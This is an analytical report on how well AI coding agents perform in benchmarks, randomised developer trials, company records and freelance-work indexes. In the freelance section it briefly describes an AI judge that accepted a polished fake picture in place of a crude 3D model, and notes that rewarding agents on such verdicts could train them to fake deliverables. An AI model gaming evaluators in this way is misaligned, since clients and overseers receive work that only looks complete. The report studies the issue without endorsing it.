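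Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, the best result of any model at the launch in June 2026. The prompts included each project's rules on testing, formatting and style, so telling an agent the rules evidently doesn't remove the problem. The scores don't measure what share of everyday patches is acceptable, however, because the tasks are meant to be hard. The launch post also gives no score for human programmers under the same criteria. Humans could score well below 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches.

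Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code that the prompt doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The other six models fell by 19 to 27 points. They had all scored within 11 points of the leader on the old version, so the new version separates the models more clearly. The weaker models might be less thorough or worse at large changes, or developers might have tuned them to the older version's style of task. Cognition offers no evidence on the last possibility.

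The standard is also now higher than what projects accept in practice. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the original had missed. Cognition has kept the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also stops outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses Cognition's results and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

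The same two models rank highest on an independent benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026). It consists of 100 change requests by practising engineers in 87 projects, with graders that combine partial credit and must-pass criteria. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this result shows that the models are unreliable on hard work of this kind, but it gives little evidence about how they handle routine fixes.

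*SWE-Gate* (2026) is closer to SWE-bench. It turns requirements that reviewers raised during real code reviews, such as compatibility with existing code, into separate tests. Many repairs that pass the functional tests fail these. Developers could use such tests as training rewards as easily as SWE-bench's, which would teach agents the requirements that reviewers can express as tests.

### What happens to agents' real pull requests

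Agents also submit pull requests to live projects, where maintainers' decisions have consequences, and acceptance rates vary widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular projects. An analysis of 25,264 others, reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), found a merge rate of about 81%. In most of those cases, one developer handled the whole process and had often requested the change. That developer's approval is a weaker test of the code than approval by a maintainer who receives a stranger's patch.

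Comparing agents with people is misleading unless they work on the same projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests that change the configuration of servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of those written by people and 87.4% of those written with an agent whose use the submitter hadn't disclosed. Within the same project, however, the rate for undisclosed agents was 4.0 points lower than the rate for people, so agents must have been more common in projects that accept most changes. When submitters disclosed the agent, the gap within a project was 10.4 points. Reviewers may be harsher on code they know an agent wrote, or people may disclose an agent mainly when they have done less of the work themselves.

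The gap was much larger in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), where projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Once a reviewer had approved a pull request, the rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%. Without approval, projects merged 12% of agents' pull requests and 61% of people's. Most of the overall gap came from these unapproved pull requests, since the agents' overall rate would have been about 73% if projects had merged theirs as often as people's. One likely reason is that established contributors can merge their own work without a formal review, an ability that reflects their position in the project as much as the quality of their code.

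Many rejections have little to do with quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which one team examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests broke. Larger changes were also less likely to be accepted. The paper also cites a better-controlled comparison, in which pull requests written with Claude Code had a lower merge rate than others by the same developers in the same projects.

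A merge doesn't prove that a person examined the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents. The figure for human pull requests was 52.93%.

Merging code also doesn't prove that it works as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged fixes that were supposed to make programs faster. Eighteen clearly helped, while nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. Of 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not show that the fix worked.

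METR lists among the limits of its study that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), maintainers of large projects estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated. The question combined the two, so the answers don't show how much of the AI-generated code was bad. About three quarters of maintainers use AI tools to help vet submissions, and one project in ten bans AI-assisted contributions. Overloaded maintainers might reject unfamiliar work more quickly, or trust an AI reviewer and merge more of it, and either would change the merge rate even if the agents stayed the same.

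## Do developers finish work faster with AI tools in randomised trials?

Merge rates don't include the time a maintainer spends instructing an agent and correcting its work, which may be longer than she would have needed to write the code herself. Records of ordinary work don't reliably show whether AI saves time either, because developers decide when to use it and may save it for the tasks where it helps most. A randomised trial allows AI on some tasks and not others, chosen at random, so apart from that the two sets of tasks differ only by chance. If one set takes much longer on average, the tools are the likely cause.

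### Sixteen experts in their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

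Each developer listed real issues that needed doing, with a target of two hours or less for each, and forecast how long every issue would take with and without AI. A coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each issue. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They submitted each change for review as usual and reported how long the work had taken. METR paid them $150 an hour and checked a sample of screen recordings to see whether they had followed the rules.

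The issues ranged from minutes to hours of work, so METR used the forecasts to compare like with like. Its estimate comes from the equation

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

where T is the time an issue took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, ε is random variation, and AI is 1 if she could use the tools and 0 if she couldn't. Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. METR's result corresponds to a β of about 0.17, which means that issues took 19% longer with AI. A simple comparison of the averages gives 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly longer by the developers' own forecasts, and the equation corrects for that.

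The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate. The slowdown doesn't seem to depend on how METR measured time. It was 25% when measured by the length of screen recordings, compared with 24% from developers' reports on the same issues. Some changes had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so METR had to estimate how long revisions would take. Even when it assumed an extra hour for every such issue without AI and none for those with AI, the slowdown was 14%.

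The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. For an issue that would take two hours by hand, the measured average with AI was about 2 hours 23 minutes, while the developers thought it was about 1 hour 36 minutes. The outside experts METR surveyed were further off, with 34 economists predicting average savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

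METR considered this misjudgement a firmer finding than the slowdown and thought about leading with it. The bottom of the slowdown's confidence interval is close to zero, so a slightly different sample might have shown no slowdown, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. METR also expected the misjudgement to hold in more settings than the slowdown would.

The correlation between developers' forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so they could usually tell a long job from a short one. But they did each issue only once, either with AI or without, and had to guess how long the other way would have taken. Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have mistaken ease for speed, or knowingly accepted a slower method that they found more pleasant.

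### Why capable models didn't save time

The models scored well on benchmarks by the standards of early 2025. According to METR, the best models of the time resolved 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) lists scores of 49% for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Claude Code harness.

The trial's result doesn't seem to come from its issues being harder than those in benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 38% pass rate on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. On METR's own automatically graded tasks, the same model succeeded about half the time when a task would take a person an hour, and the 18 issues were somewhat longer. Judged by tests, then, the projects weren't unusually difficult for it. METR suspects that part of the trouble was work that tests don't check, such as documentation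 and code style.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't decide about the other ten. They call the analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The developers' over-optimism about AI is one of the five factors. They didn't have to use AI on the issues where METR allowed it, so the slowdown could persist only because they didn't notice it or didn't mind it.

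Another cause is that the developers knew the code well. They lost more time on the kinds of task they had done before, and on those they could finish from memory. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, saw no way an agent could do better there than he could.

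The size of the projects also made the tools less useful. Developers described edits that went wrong in long files and unwanted changes elsewhere that took time to find and undo. They also knew things that nobody had written down. One said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which was information the model didn't have and was hard to explain in a prompt.

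The last of the five is unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. On recorded issues where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. That comes to about 15 minutes on a job that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without. Developers also spent time writing prompts, so AI could speed up the job only if it saved more time on typing and searching than all of these steps added.

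Inexperience with the tools is harder to rule out. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours of experience with it, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his issues reduced the estimated gain for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero, which weakened the evidence that skill matters.

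The developers may also have done more with AI than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, such as additional tests, the longer completion times overstate the loss in productivity. But developers who said their issues had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

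METR did not conclude that AI slows down most programmers. It thought AI might help a lot on small new projects or in code the programmer didn't know.

### Earlier experiments

Earlier trials had mostly found gains. They tested older tools, chiefly GitHub Copilot, which at first completed the line or function a programmer was typing. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot wrote a simple web server 56% faster. A 2024 trial at Google, by Paradis and colleagues, found a 21% gain on a coding task. Becker and colleagues object that researchers made up these tasks for the experiments. A basic web server is unlike most programming work, probably resembles a lot of the model's training data, and came with automatic tests that the developers could see.

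The largest trials took place inside companies, on ordinary work. In three experiments with 4,867 developers, published in *Management Science*, those who received an AI assistant completed 26.08% more tasks (Exame, *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo*, 2026). The estimate has considerable statistical uncertainty, and less experienced developers gained more. The experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company (*One Developer Is All You Need*, 2026). Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture (*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, 2026).

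A developer with an AI assistant can double her count of finished tasks without doing more work by splitting one change into two pull requests. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each issue before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The company results still needn't conflict with METR's, because most of the 4,867 developers had probably not spent five years on the code they were changing, and the juniors gained most.

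### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts the change in time into a speed, so 1.22 means developers worked 22% faster with AI.

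| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The minus signs have confused some readers. METR's post describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) concludes that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if −18% meant that the developers were slower. Other writers use the opposite convention, in which a minus sign means a loss of speed. On domenic.me, for example, a participant in the first trial gives its interval as −40% to −2%.

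Neither late-2025 result is clearly different from zero, since both intervals include it. The evidence for a difference from the first trial is somewhat stronger. Judging by the published intervals, the gap between +19% and −18% is a little over two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. They aren't quite independent, because ten developers contributed to both. The earlier figure also includes six developers who didn't return.

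The new developers' estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. This is also surprising, because METR had recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where it had expected AI to help more. The intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be chance, but it could also come from which people and tasks entered the trial.

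### The tasks that developers kept out

METR doesn't trust its own figures, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, although the trial paid $50 an hour for work they chose themselves. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

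Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The true average saving is

(7 × 5% + 3 × 60%) / 10 = 21.5%

If she submits only the seven, the trial measures a 5% time saving. The coin flip gives a fair comparison on the tasks she submits, but it can't correct for the ones she withheld, so METR would still measure 5% however many such developers it recruited.

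By the same sum, the new developers would have to have withheld about 29% of their tasks for their measured 4% saving to hide a true saving of 20%, if AI would have saved 60% of the time on each withheld task. The survey doesn't show whether they withheld that many, because the 30 to 50% who said they withheld tasks would include a developer who withheld one task in 50 as well as one who withheld half. METR (2026) thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and of tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

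METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, so some of the developers who stayed away may have objected to the money rather than the working conditions. Some of the difference between the +19% and the −18% could therefore come from who was willing to work for less.

Some developers dropped tasks after these had been randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which she couldn't use AI. If developers drop the hardest of the tasks that forbid AI, the ones they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. METR's equation corrects for tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for those that turned out harder than expected.

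Agents also make it unclear what counts as time spent on a task. If a developer takes 10 minutes to instruct an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then reviews the result for 10, the task took an hour by the clock but 20 minutes of her attention. The trial's result depends on which of the two she reports. Some developers told METR they found this difficult to judge. Others said the quality of the finished work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so equal times might not mean equal work.

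An outside blogger, TFD (2026), searched the public data for signs of larger gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases with the highest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions and the one-hour threshold to favour a large effect, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

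The 12% figure shows that the developers could partly predict where AI would help. It also suggests that the tasks they kept back would have gained more than the ones they submitted, which supports METR's suspicion. But even the favourable cases in the existing data fall well short of the 60% in the worked example.

METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It bases this belief largely on conversations with participants, and the first trial had shown how unreliable such impressions are. Developers' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence, because refusing cost them money. But they could also have refused because working by hand had become tedious. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

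### Faster work and more valuable work

People's own estimates have kept rising. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of the work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

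METR drew the distinction because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand and that her project hardly needs. Suppose she spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on main work that would have taken 36 hours without AI, and 10 hours on dashboards that would have taken 84. All of this would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is working three times as fast. If her team considers the dashboards worth 20 hours of main work done without AI, her week's output is worth 56 such hours, or 1.4 times as much as she would have produced in 40 hours without AI.

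Trials can have the same problem. If developers submit tasks they would have done anyway, the result leaves out any new work that AI makes possible. If they choose tasks because AI makes them quick, the result may show a large time saving on work that matters little. METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials plausibly fell somewhere between these two cases.

The survey has clear weaknesses. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR leans toward thinking this is because they had learned from its earlier findings to discount their impressions. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

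Respondents also estimated their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was under way that month, and its participants also believed they were faster when they were slower. The survey covers different people doing more varied work, so their estimate could be right, but apart from that trial, METR knows of no study that compared perceived and measured gains in the same group.

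The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence too. It had a language model estimate the salaries. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce for their employers, so the amount they would give up may have more to do with how pleasant the tools make their work.

### Trials in which everyone uses AI

METR has proposed several ways around the selection problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to work without AI for a while. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on all her tasks or on none. She would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but developers who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. The estimate would also be less precise. When METR randomises by task, it can compare each developer's tasks with AI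 to her tasks without it. If it randomised 57 developers instead, differences between quick and slow programmers would add to the noise.

METR could also give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose what to submit. It has since tried a version of this in which nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

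METR published this pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full studies. The pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working by hand. Its result can't be combined directly with those of the 2025 trials, which measured open-source work with earlier tools. A program's running time is also easy to measure automatically, as success is on tasks in training environments, and the newer model's advantage might be smaller on work where success is harder to define.

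### What trials can show about a benchmark score

A benchmark measures what an agent can do alone, while these trials measure how long a person takes when she may use one. The formula for delegated work, r + (1 − p)t, helps to compare the two (t is the developer's time by hand, r her time instructing and checking, and p the chance of a usable result). A 19% slowdown means that

r = (p + 0.19) · t

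If agents had finished half of the trial's issues acceptably, in line with their SWE-bench Verified scores, developers would have had to spend 69% of the time they needed by hand on instructions and checking to end up 19% slower. The screen recordings show that they spent much less. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting took about 13% of their actual time, or about 15% of the time they would have needed by hand, and writing prompts took some more. If all of this came to 30% of the time needed by hand, a 19% slowdown would mean that agents finished only 11% of the issues acceptably.

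The 11% figure is very rough, because developers in early 2025 didn't hand over whole issues and wait. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the issues where they could use AI and its chat in 48%, often for only part of the job, and a failed attempt might still have taught them something. Even so, the calculation makes it unlikely that the time spent supervising an agent explains the whole gap between its benchmark score and the slowdown. The agents probably also succeeded less often by the developers' standards than by the benchmark's.

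A trial alone can't show which of the benchmark's faults caused this, because memorised answers, lenient tests and unfamiliarity with the project would all lower p in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the agent's work directly, as METR did when it had maintainers review patches.

A trial that finds no time savings doesn't prove that an agent's benchmark score is inflated. A score of 50% could be accurate, yet the agent might still save no time for an expert who can fix the same bug in ten minutes. Conversely, an agent that can't finish any task alone would score zero on a pass/fail benchmark, but it may save a newcomer hours by explaining an unfamiliar library.

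AI models also improve faster than trials can test them. By August 2025, a month after METR published its first result, the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were around 70 to 75%, and the models that most participants had used were no longer the best. Between METR's two trials, benchmark scores rose, and the estimated effect of AI changed from slowing developers down to saving them a little time. The rise in scores may not explain that change, because the participants, projects, pay and working methods also changed.

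METR's fixed-task design could test more directly whether models with higher benchmark scores save people more time, and by how much. Researchers would randomly assign people to different models on a varied set of tasks. The comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 covers one pair of models on one task, too few to estimate that relationship.

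## What do company and market records show about agents in use?

Trials measure how long one person takes to do one task. A company also wants to know how much more its whole staff produces with agents, and its records can show this over months or years as employees choose when to use them. But the developers who adopt AI first are often already the most productive, so researchers have to estimate what they would have produced without it.

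### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

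That raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured the change in each developer's output after first using it, then divided by the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36, a factor of 1.8, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.8/1.2, or 1.5 times the output. By this method, the company's developers were producing 1.46 times as much in April 2026 as they would have without AI.

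The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Before they adopted AI, new users had not been increasing their output faster than their colleagues, which supports the assumption. But a developer might have started using AI in the same month that she decided to work harder. The estimated effect, averaged over all the months after adoption, also ranges from 14 to 42% depending on the statistical technique, and the lower estimates are not clearly different from zero.

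The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Larger pull requests are weak evidence of more useful work, though, because agents often write more code than a job needs. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, but the records don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or ones the agents had introduced.

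The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in large, mature projects. However, the newer repositories used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

### How review limits the gain

Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and a team has 400 hours a week for both. It finishes 50 changes a week. If agents make writing three times as fast, each change takes four hours in all and the team finishes 100. If writing takes no time at all, the team finishes 200. In general, if writing takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, output grows by a factor of

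1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

When s is 0.75, the gain is at most fourfold, however good the agents become. Reaching even that would require people who used to write code to spend the time they save on reviewing. If only a few senior engineers are allowed to review, and they have 100 hours a week for it in total, the team will still finish 50 changes a week and the rest will wait for review.

A company can avoid the review queue by reviewing less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

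| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

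The company's records show no sudden loss of quality. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before. After merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is also hard to interpret, because a project that reviews less strictly will merge more bad code.

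Other organisations show parts of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers checked about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific people. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without AI. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

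### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to find when each first used an AI tool. Many programmers now use AI privately, which makes current non-users hard to identify, so the researchers paired each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

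They estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers using all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, the 180% rise quoted in news reports. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked in 1.5 times as many repositories, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the versions meant for users.

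Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by stages that still depend on people. They estimate how easily extra AI output can replace human effort in the next stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without more human work. For a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

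where X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26%.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it describes the pattern without proving its cause. Release schedules are another possible cause. A team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year however much code it writes, and each version may contain more. The 30% may therefore understate how much new software users are getting.

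To check whether more software reached users, the team looked at four marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all in SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

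This is weak evidence about the agents' abilities. An app can work well and still find no users, because people have limited time for apps and may never come across it. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps were poor or hard to discover. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is a large part of programmers' work.

One estimate of the gain in output for programmers in general is much smaller than the one for adopters of AI tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly output of public code by only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code must therefore have replaced code that people would have written anyway. That could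 still save them time, but a count of contributions wouldn't show it.

### How much help agents need

Company records can also show how often people have to step in to help an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's own researchers use coding agents. An automatic classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

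Benchmarks normally allow no interventions, so OpenAI's success rates and a benchmark score measure different things. Suppose agents complete 80 of 100 tasks and a researcher intervenes in 45 of those 80. On a benchmark, the agents would have solved between 35 and 80, depending on how many of the 45 they would have finished without intervention. Some interventions probably correct a run that would otherwise fail, while others add a requirement the researcher forgot to mention. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they have good reason to hold back those they expect an agent to get wrong.

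By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The total running time doesn't show how long an agent typically works before someone checks it, because many researchers run several at once. A researcher running four agents could check each one every half hour, and they would still log four hours of work for every hour of hers.

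OpenAI says that writing code and running experiments have become faster but that the overall pace of research probably hasn't kept up. Its people still decide what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a very small part of what the agents produce. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power also limits research. OpenAI was buying more of it while the number of experiments per researcher grew, so agents can't be the only cause of that growth.

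### Freelance projects and what a client would accept

The clearest evidence outside software comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a measure of how much freelance work AI can do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000, that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

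The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The agents also had better harnesses by then, so the rise may not be due to the models alone. Scale, which helped to build the index, also sells training data for raising scores on it. The improvement could partly reflect training on similar projects, though nothing public shows whether these models were trained on that data.

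Fable 5 produced 38 acceptable deliverables out of 240, so its usefulness depends partly on the cost of the failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed it up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of $600 for the human work. The true cost is lower, because the Center set the limit so that few projects would reach it. But a client would also have to spend time checking which deliverables were good.

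The Center for AI Safety then tested whether an AI model could replace the human evaluators. It built an agent that opened both deliverables and judged them as a client would, and set the agent's threshold so that its acceptance rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. The agent accepted work from newer models far too often.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automatic judge |
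|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its mistakes resemble those of the test suites that passed code maintainers later refused. In one project, the client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but the Center thinks automatic judges miss such flaws because they are bad at operating professional software. A developer who used this judge's verdicts to reward an agent could end up training it to fake pictures.

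Agents also seem to do better when tasks are described in more detail. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, gives detailed instructions. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, human raters preferred the leading model's answer to the professional's in 47% of cases in 2025, while the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when it came out that October. The index uses the briefs freelancers received, which are less detailed. But it also has more projects that require video or 3D software, so the difference in instructions can't explain the whole gap.

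Even the freelance index differs from real employment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined both tests and a third called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job. The agents in the freelance index receive a brief and files, and nobody pays for what they deliver. Unlike freelancers, they don't have to find clients, ask what they mean or revise the work when they change their minds.

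### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Companies that sell AI services sometimes express the gap between benchmarks and real use as a single number. Firstsource's blog post *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* reports a 37% gap between agents' performance in the laboratory and in deployment. According to the post, the figure comes from a 2025 paper on a framework called CLEAR, which drew on production data from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other companies.

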